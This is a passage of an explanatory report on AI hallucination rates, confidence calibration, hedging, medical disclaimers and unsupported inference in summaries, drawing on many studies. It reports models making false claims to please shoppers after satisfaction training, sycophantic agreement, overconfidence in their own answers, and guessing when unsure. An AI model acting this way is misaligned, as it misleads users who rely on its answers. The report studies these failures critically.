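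Anthropic's models also show that a rise in accuracy can come with more guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured so far, 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change, although a leaderboard based only on accuracy would have shown an improvement.

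### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

Astra's 51% is much higher than the hallucination rate OpenAI published when it launched the model on September 3, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Early that afternoon, the published rate for Astra was 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. it was 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the following evening, both rates were back to their original values.

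OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. It said the changes were fixes to make the numbers its best estimate. That may be so, but if a few points of noise are normal, a rate of 4.2% is hard to distinguish from one of 2%, and neither deserves much weight. Both versions of the numbers put Astra well below its predecessor.

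OpenAI's 4.2% figure comes from an internal test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document for Astra gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. The gap between 4.2% and the 51% on AA-Omniscience could be partly due to different denominators, since the 51% excludes every question Astra got right. Astra answered about 19% of all AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, which is still more than four times OpenAI's figure. The rest of the gap presumably reflects different questions or conditions, such as whether the model could search, but nobody outside the company can tell without those details. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, what the model could look up and which answers were counted in the denominator.

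### Whether false answers are inevitable

Some proofs seem to make incentives secondary. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, two of the researchers behind the incentive argument, published *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*. It proved an earlier form of their lower limit on errors, in a simplified setting where the model could not decline to answer.

A broader argument comes from the theory of computation. If every possible language model were on a numbered list, there could be a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model would then get at least one question wrong. More data or a larger network could not prevent this, because any improved model would already be on the list.

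OpenAI's reply that a model can abstain applies here too. If model 2 answers "I don't know" to question 2, it fails to give the right answer but says nothing false. A program that looks up capital cities in a correct table and declines to answer anything else will never state a falsehood. So the proofs rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that makes no false statements. The practical issue is how many right answers a model has to give up to avoid false ones.

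Google's models give some idea of how much accuracy a model loses by guessing less. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original AA-Omniscience questions. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on that version in September 2026, and its accuracy was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an intermediate model. The loss of accuracy is modest compared with the drop in false answers, though the models differ in many other ways. Argon's further fall to 4% is weaker evidence because it partly coincides with the change of questions.

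Abstention works only if doubtful answers can be distinguished from sound ones. The SimpleQA check identified doubtful answers by looking for disagreement between two attempts. After the check, between 9% and 20% of the questions still got a wrong answer, presumably mostly because the model had made the same mistake twice.

Argon also complicates the incentive argument. If accuracy scores had as much influence as Kalai and colleagues suggest, Google and OpenAI would have had good reason not to release Argon and GPT-5-mini, which were less accurate than their predecessors. Developers evidently trade accuracy for caution at times. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The SimpleQA experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a safeguard, but not that any company rejected one because of a leaderboard. Scoring is probably one of several pressures to guess.

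### What users want from an answer

Users may also push models towards guessing. An assistant that declined 63% of questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, could easily lose users to a rival that always offers an answer. Post-training rewards replies that people prefer, so a preference for confident answers could encourage guessing even without benchmarks. *Machine Bullshit* found that training on human feedback made models more indifferent to the truth, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, better leaderboards would help less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

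We don't know how strong the objection is, because the SimpleQA experiment measured scores and not which replies people would choose. SimpleQA also consists of obscure questions, such as which years a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. A cautious model would need to decline everyday questions far less often, so it would annoy fewer people than one would expect from the 63%.

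Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. In this respect, an ordinary test with no stated rule is closer to real use than one with an open rubric. A model that obeys a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes when nobody mentions them. The researchers suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure how well a model judges unstated stakes if their hidden penalties reflected the harm of each error, but they acknowledge that harms are difficult to assess.

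The tenant asks what the letter means but doesn't indicate how much a mistake would matter, so a model would have to work that out for itself. A wrong deadline for the renewal form could cost the tenant $2,600 over a year, while a wrong guess about why the electrician is coming would cost almost nothing. A single confidence threshold for the whole reply would therefore be too strict for the guess about the electrician or too lax for the deadline. Kalai and colleagues describe the choice between answering and abstaining as deliberately simple, and it does not fit a reply that makes several claims. In a good reply, the model would give the deadline, which is in the letter, and say that it does not know which New Zealand law applies.

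## Does a model's confidence match its accuracy, in numbers and in words?

A chatbot can express degrees of doubt between stating something flatly and saying "I don't know". It could tell the tenant that a tribunal would "probably" take their side, or put the chance at 70%. These words and numbers are useful only if the model is right about as often as they suggest.

### Three things called confidence

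Researchers use the word "confidence" for three things, which this report names separately. Suppose the tenant asks whether the landlord may raise the rent in May, and the chatbot answers "Yes". The probability the model gave the token "Yes", say 0.6, is its internal probability. If the tenant then asks how sure it is, the number it gives, say 90%, is its stated confidence. The certainty its prose conveys is its worded confidence, which is higher in "Your landlord has every right to do this" than in "Your landlord can probably do this".

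Nothing forces them to agree. The stated 90% is itself predicted text, so it need not reflect the 0.6.

A model's internal probabilities apply to words rather than claims, so "31 March" and "the end of March" split the probability of a single deadline. These probabilities also become misleading when a model reasons before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Most chatbot users can't see these probabilities anyway.

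### Calibration error on ten invented answers

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

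> ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers ten questions about tenancy law and gets seven right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 25 points | 10 points |
| 55% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 45 points | 9 points |

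The last column adds up to 27 points, or an ECE of 0.27. The model's average confidence is 79% and its accuracy is 70%, so its overconfidence is only 9 points. The two answers at 55% were both right, and this underconfidence cancels half of the overconfidence in the other bins. Errors don't cancel in ECE, but ECE doesn't show their direction, so many studies report both figures.

Neither figure measures whether the model's confidence helps identify wrong answers. If the model had given all ten answers 70% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the tenant would not know which answers to check. Small bins are another weakness, since two answers account for a third of the total here.

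### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues gave eleven models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, as well as older and smaller ones. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. The researchers had registered their analysis plan before running the tests, which left less room for picking out striking results afterwards.

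Results differed widely between tests, which the average does not show. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They scored much higher on science trivia and reading comprehension, where all but the smallest model were underconfident. The logic result is based on only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped any question that at least one model had not answered in a usable format.

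Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the real chance was 92.0%.

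People show the same pattern, overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists have long called the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, even without vanity or a wish to impress. A model that always states 75% confidence is overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 90% right. Users therefore get too little warning on hard questions, where they need it most.

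Reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models on LifeEval. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their confidence correlated more strongly with the real probability (0.94, against 0.48). For Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, stated confidence averaged about 80% on predictions that had a 53% chance of being right.

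It is not clear how far this improvement carries over to advice. The uncertainty in LifeEval is about the world, and a model can calculate it from life tables, which may have been in its training data. The tenant's question depends on whether the model knows New Zealand law, and no table gives the probability that it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE on LifeEval, at 0.025. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested the same model on 6,000 questions with fixed answers. The model stated 99.5% confidence on average and got 80.9% right. On trivia, it stated 99.9% and got 60.3% right.

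These numbers are provisional, because the paper shows signs of faulty data. Its main conclusion is that the weakest models are the most overconfident, similar to the Dunning-Kruger effect in people. This conclusion depends largely on Kimi K2, which scored 6.6% on a test with four options, where guessing would get about 25%. For two models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported spread of confidence scores is also impossibly large for their averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

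### Confidence in the model's own answers

Pretraining tends to produce fairly well-calibrated probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how post-training changes this, testing six open models before and after it on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13 points. Using the chat format, in which markers separate the user's text from the assistant's, raised ECE by almost 3 points more. Together, post-training and the chat format raised average ECE from about 6% to 22%.

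The researchers then tested whether models favour their own answers. They showed a model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. All six models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, by an average of 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

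The paper's abstract reports this as "up to 26%" higher confidence, but that is the average across the six models for the method with the largest effect. For Qwen3 30B, the difference was 46 points. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. In this experiment it was no such evidence, because the researchers had put every option into the model's turn, including the three wrong ones for each question.

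The researchers therefore let the model answer first, then presented its answer in a new prompt as the user's text and asked for a confidence level. This lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on the exam questions, depending on how they asked. The method needs no retraining, and a user can imitate it by pasting the answer into a new chat.

The improvement is partly due to the test's design. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so lowering confidence across the board would have improved the ECE. The models also remained far too confident. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The prompts were also neutral, whereas a real user who pastes in an answer may seem to believe it, and a sycophantic model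 might then agree.

Stated confidence also changes with the role a model plays. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. A user who begins with "You are an experienced housing lawyer" may therefore get a higher confidence score without a better answer. Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence significantly by asking for the confidence first and the answer in a separate prompt. This fits models' bias towards their own answers, because the model has not yet answered when it states its confidence.

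Debating an opponent doesn't reliably lower a model's confidence either. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, held 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%, but in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished at 75% or higher. Even when a model debated a copy of itself and was told its chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

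The debate's design may explain part of the models' high confidence. Each model stated its confidence before it saw the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side than from the other. The extra speech explains the rise in confidence less well, because it matters less as the debate goes on. A debate also gives the model a side to defend, whereas in an ordinary chat a model under pressure may give way to the user.

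### Stated scores and internal probabilities

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence rises and falls with the internal probability of its answer, which it could do even if the stated numbers were too high. Thirty open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered questions with fixed answer options from eight tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The average correlation between the rating and the internal probability was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

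Much of this happens because many models gave almost every answer a score near the top of the scale, and scores that barely vary can't track differences between answers. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text at the start of a prompt all raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the internal probability. Telling a model to base its score on its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

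The confidence scores were still useful. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer each question 16 times. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. So an answer the model scores 9 may deserve more trust than one it scores 6, even if a 9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

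A low correlation also doesn't prove that stated confidence is less reliable than internal probability. Post-training distorts internal probabilities too, and when Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. But the results count against the assumption that a chatbot gets its stated percentage from an internal measure of confidence.

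### Hedges, certainty and what training rewards

Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring confidence expressed in words. Outside the laboratory, models usually express confidence only in words. Few tenants ask for a percentage, and a confident tone can affect how much they rely on the answer.

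Hedges such as "probably", "may" and "it seems" make a sentence sound less certain, while "clearly" and "always" make it sound more certain. A sentence with neither, such as "Section 12 entitles you to refuse the increase", already sounds certain. A model therefore has to add words to express doubt, and post-training can teach it not to.

People can't rate every reply that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. They then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Jixuan Leng and others, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. Suppose two replies give the tenant the same wrong deadline, and one of them adds "but please check this". Leaving out the hedge won't lower a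 reply's score unless the reward model can detect that the deadline is wrong. If the unhedged reply scores higher, training makes unhedged wording more likely.

Training a model for immediate user satisfaction can make it much more likely to state unsupported or false claims, as an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* shows. A small Llama model played a shopping assistant and answered questions about product features. When it had no information about a feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before this training and in 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

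The researchers found that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the model's internal probability that a statement is true and whether the model asserts it. The index is near 0 if assertions follow the internal probability and near 1 if they are unrelated to it. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because it asserts what it believes is false, which matches Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. The training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers trained two small models to please shoppers, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

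The same training also increased "weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", by 26.8%. Human raters agreed poorly on what counts as a weasel word, so the exact figure means little. But a model can evidently become less honest while hedging more. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure this Act applies in New Zealand" knows what to check, whereas "Some tenants may have options in certain cases" is so vague that it can't be wrong and gives the tenant no useful information.

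### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models often hedge at length in their intermediate steps, with remarks such as "wait, let me check that again". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, examined whether this hesitation reflects internal doubt. Another model scored the wording of each step for decisiveness, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this with an estimate of internal confidence on the same scale:

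> faithfulness of a step = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A step with a decisiveness of 0.5 and an internal confidence of 0.9 would score 0.6.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long worked solutions in mathematics and science. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training. Its internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79, and its overall faithfulness score fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The Qwen model showed a similar drop in decisiveness. Both models sounded more hesitant after training, without a matching fall in internal confidence. In separate tests of other reasoning models, asking them to express uncertainty faithfully improved accuracy but left faithfulness about the same.

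These results depend heavily on how internal confidence is measured. Gani and colleagues estimated it from token probabilities, from activity in the network's last layer, and from whether the model repeats a step when it continues again from the same point. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but at only 0.10 with the repetition estimate. A model may not have a single internal level of confidence for its prose to match.

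Hedging that doesn't match a model's internal probabilities can still be justified if the model is often wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 6% of the answers right, yet its reasoning had a decisiveness of 0.68. More hesitation would have given a more accurate impression, whatever its internal probabilities were. Gani and colleagues didn't report accuracy for the Llama and Qwen comparison, so the extra hesitation there may have been appropriate. They also scored the intermediate steps, which many users never read, and a model could hesitate throughout those steps but state its conclusion without hedging.

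### The decline of medical disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "I am an AI and not a doctor" is a cruder form of caution. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 patient questions and 1,500 medical images to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

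The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

For medical images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but its own results for the four 2025 models average about 10%. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Disclaimers had almost disappeared from the other three companies' models.

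Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count, so a reply that told a patient to go straight to hospital could be counted as having no disclaimer. The models they tested, in early 2025, are all now old.

Even in 2022, the disclaimers were often missing where a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its replies about mental health, but in only 9.6% of those about test results and 0.3% about drug safety and interactions.

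Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, with wording that depends on how serious the case is. They found that models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They consider this dangerous because accurate models still make mistakes, and their readers have less reason to expect them. The danger is real, but a standard disclaimer does little to reduce it. It tells patients what kind of source they are reading, but not which sentences are doubtful. Repeating the same disclaimer in every reply, like stating 70% confidence in every answer, doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

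### Developers' norms and the case against constant hedging

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority. It includes the default "Express uncertainty". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists this default in the February 2025 version as a guideline, which ranks below the rule "Do not lie".

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, treats calibration as part of honesty. According to a summary by hugobowne, honesty in the document also means avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which is being vague so as not to take a position. The document describes excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty. Most of the models in the studies above came out before the constitution, so those studies can't show whether it has changed anything.

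There is a good case for treating caution as a drawback. Models are already underconfident on easy questions, and more doubt would make their calibration on those questions worse. Hedges stop working as warnings once they appear in every sentence. They can also do direct harm, since a tenant who reads that the rent "may" rise and that they "might want to consider" returning the form could easily miss the 31 March deadline and lose the old rent.

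The best argument for general caution is that readers often can't check an answer, and a confident mistake in medicine or law can do serious harm. That justifies more doubt where the model is likely to be wrong. But the model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to where that is, and training that rewards an assured tone can make it less reliable. Adding caution to every answer doesn't solve this, because it would cast as much doubt on the real deadline as on the invented Act.

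## How do models read more into a text or a dataset than is there?

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a study that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the study dated from 2019 and proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, was not about memory and contained no figure of 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change.

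The wrong year contradicts the source. The memory effect is an addition, since nothing in the paper is about memory. A summary can also draw a conclusion that the source doesn't support. For example, Claude could have written that the workshops made people care more about the environment. The paper does mention the workshops, the people and the environment, but an analysis of finished poems can't by itself show that anyone's attitude changed. Researchers who study summarisation often call a contradiction an intrinsic error and an addition an extrinsic one. Unsupported conclusions are hard to place in either category, because they add a link between things that are in the source.

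A model can misrepresent a text even when what it adds is true. New Zealand landlords must give at least 60 days' notice of a rent increase. If a chatbot told the tenant in Wellington "The letter explains that you are entitled to 60 days' notice", the rule would be right, but this explanation isn't in the letter. A tenant who looked for the passage to show the landlord would not find it. If the chatbot instead presented the rule as New Zealand law, it would be useful, because the tenant would know where to check it.

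### Five kinds of unsupported inference

The examples in this table are invented.

| Inference | What the source contains | What the model concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | Dog owners in a survey have lower blood pressure. | Getting a dog lowers blood pressure. |
| Motive from wording | A manager signs off with "Regards", not the usual "Kind regards". | The manager is annoyed. |
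| Diagnosis from a symptom | A patient complains of thirst and tiredness. | The patient has diabetes. |
| General rule from one case | A tribunal cut the rent of one mouldy flat. | Tribunals cut the rent when a flat has mould. |
| Silence read as denial | Nobody mentions chest pain during a consultation. | The patient denies having chest pain. |

Any of these conclusions could be right, and most are sensible guesses. A good doctor would test the thirsty patient for diabetes. The mistake is presenting a guess as something the source establishes, and changing a few words can often fix it. Writing "this could be diabetes" gives the doctor something to check. Hedging wouldn't fix the last example, because an accurate note would state that nobody asked about chest pain. A doctor who reads that the patient denied it may not ask either.

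Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found an example in a 2026 test. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, treated a lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence that preparations for a project called Number 10 North had begun before Andy Burnham was elected MP for Makerfield. The notice was real but had nothing to do with the project.

Next-word prediction plausibly explains many of these errors. Summaries of research usually report a finding, often with a percentage, and clinical notes often list symptoms that the patient denies. A model that has learned these patterns tends to fill in such details even when they are absent from the document it was given. The tenant's fake Act came from the same gap-filling, but here the user has supplied a text that could have prevented the error.

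### From correlation to cause

Models can make the same mistake with data. In another invented example, a user pastes in the records of 200 eviction cases and asks whether lawyers help tenants keep their homes.

| Cases | Kept home, with a lawyer | Kept home, without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious arrears | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Minor arrears | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All cases | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

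Tenants with a lawyer did better than those without one, both among tenants in serious arrears and among the rest. But tenants in serious arrears hire lawyers more often and also lose their homes more often, so the overall results for tenants with lawyers look worse. A model that compared only the totals would conclude that lawyers do harm. The results within each group don't prove that the lawyers helped, since tenants who can afford one may differ in other ways, and the spreadsheet doesn't record income.

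Sometimes a pattern of correlations settles what causes what. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test called Corr2Cause to see whether models can tell when it does. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, no other variables are involved, and no effects cancel out exactly. Then A and B must both cause C, as rain and a sprinkler both make a lawn wet. If C caused both, or if one affected the other through C, A and B would correlate with each other.

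Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on more than 200,000 such problems, and the models did little better than random guessing. Extra training on the task raised their scores, but the gains shrank when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables. In *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), Sun, Nogueira and Silva gave part of the test to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. It still had an F1 score of only 32.7 out of 100, a measure that drops both when a model accepts invalid conclusions and when it misses valid ones. Having the model first lay out the given relations as a graph raised the score to 48.3. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized model, and the best models have become far stronger at formal reasoning since 2025, so these results are poor evidence about what they can do now.

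A model that could solve such puzzles could still make a simpler error of word choice, such as writing that one thing "reduces" another when the paper says only that the two are "associated". Illingworth no longer gets invented references but now finds correlations reported as causes, and researchers' own stated limitations presented as key findings. This is one user's experience, but Illingworth also cites a 2026 study in which six models summarised 100 peer-reviewed papers. The study measured "causal overreach" in the summaries, and its results suggest that cautionary instructions in the prompt can make the error less common. If an instruction can reduce the error, at least some of it comes from how models write by default and not from an inability to tell correlation from cause.

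### Counting supported claims

Automated measures of faithfulness usually split an interpretation into short claims, compare each claim with the source and count how many the source supports:

> faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Some measures compare the source with the claim using an entailment model, which is trained to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Other measures ask a general-purpose language model to make the comparison.

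Suppose a chatbot sends the tenant this reply: "Unless you return the form, your weekly rent will rise from $550 to $600 on 1 May. You have until 15 April to return it. Landlords in New Zealand must give at least 60 days' notice of an increase. The extra rent will pay for the electrical work."

| Claim | Checked against the letter | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|
| The rent will rise to $600 on 1 May unless the tenant returns the form | Supported | True |
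| The form is due by 15 April | Contradicted | False |
| Landlords must give 60 days' notice | Not in the letter | True |
| The extra rent will pay for the electrical work | Not in the letter | Unknown |

The letter supports one claim in four, so faithfulness is 25%. Two of the four are true, so a test of truth would give 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that works much like this one but measures truth. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each true, false or unsure. Such a test would mark the claim about 60 days' notice as true, but would have trouble checking the claim about the electrician, because this landlord's plans for the money aren't on the web.

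The score also depends on how the program splits the text into claims. It could split the first sentence of the reply into four: the rent is now $550, it would become $600, the change would come on 1 May, and returning the form would prevent it. The letter supports all four, so the same reply's faithfulness would rise from 25% to 57% (four claims in seven). The score doesn't penalize omissions. A reply that mentioned only the electrician's visit would be 100% faithful, even though the tenant could miss the deadline by relying on it.

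Judge models make mistakes too. When OpenAI used a model to find errors in answers to typical ChatGPT requests, people who independently assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch errors the people had missed. The model may therefore be more accurate than the agreement rate suggests, because the human judgments that researchers usually use to validate such tools also contain mistakes.

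Results also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. In the same test, the hallucination rate of GPT-5's reasoning version, the share of factual claims with an error, was 65% lower than o3's, and it gave 78% fewer answers with at least one major error.

### Texts that competent readers read differently

The method assumes that a source either supports a claim or does not. That is true of a claim about a rent increase, but not of much of what people mean by interpretation. One critic may argue that Hamlet delays because he doubts the ghost, another that grief has paralysed him. Both can quote the play, though it entails neither reading. An entailment test would mark both as unsupported and give full marks to a plot summary, so a model trained to score well on it would learn to avoid interpreting anything.

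The rule "No vehicles in the park", which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used in the 1950s, is a standard example among lawyers. It clearly bans cars, but its words alone don't settle whether it bans bicycles. A court would look at the rule's purpose and at earlier decisions, but a program that compares a claim with one sentence doesn't have that information.

With religious texts, the test can even mark the established reading as a contradiction. Exodus demands "an eye for an eye", which rabbinic tradition takes to mean that the offender must pay compensation. That reading looks like an error when checked against the verse alone, although the Talmud supports it with lengthy argument.

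A sensible response is to have the model name whose reading it is giving. "Rabbinic tradition takes this to mean compensation" is a claim about a body of texts, so a judge with the right texts can check it. The judge can also check quotations, dates and statements about who argued what. These checks don't measure whether an interpretation is good, and neither would agreement among several judge models, since models trained on similar text may share a preference for the most common reading. But the checks do separate a contested reading, such as finding grief in Hamlet's delay, from an invented one, such as finding it in a line Shakespeare never wrote.

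### Notes of medical consultations

Clinical notes suit this kind of measurement better, because they can be checked against a transcript of what the doctor and patient said. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations using 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, and doctors checked all 12,999 sentences.

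The doctors found 191 sentences that the transcripts did not support, a hallucination rate of 1.47%. They classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, but the doctors classed only about 17% of those as major.

A doctor signs a whole note, so the share of notes with errors matters as well as the 1.47% rate per sentence. If a note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, about 36% of notes will contain at least one unsupported sentence. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that share but leave some notes with several unsupported sentences.

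The rates are averages over all 18 set-ups, including poor ones that the researchers later improved. With better prompts and workflows, they brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. No doctors wrote notes for the same consultations, which weakens that comparison. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells software for writing such notes. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the rates are out of date, but the study remains a good example of how to measure these errors because it counts them by sentence, reports omissions separately and grades each error by the harm it could do.

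### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the most widely quoted figure on news answers, which is much higher. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries ask the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. The journalists graded about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistants separated opinion from fact.

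They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, affected 20%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The BBC had run a similar test on its own about six months earlier, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests.

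The 45% would include an accurate answer that credited the wrong broadcaster, so it is not a rate of false answers, although people sometimes quote it as one. The graders also worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants use and compete with, which gave them both expertise and an interest in the outcome. The 20% is closer to what the clinical study measured, but it counts whole answers. If a typical answer makes ten claims and errors fall independently, major errors in about 2.2% of claims would put at least one in 20% of answers. So the news assistants may not have been much less accurate per claim than the system that wrote the clinical notes.

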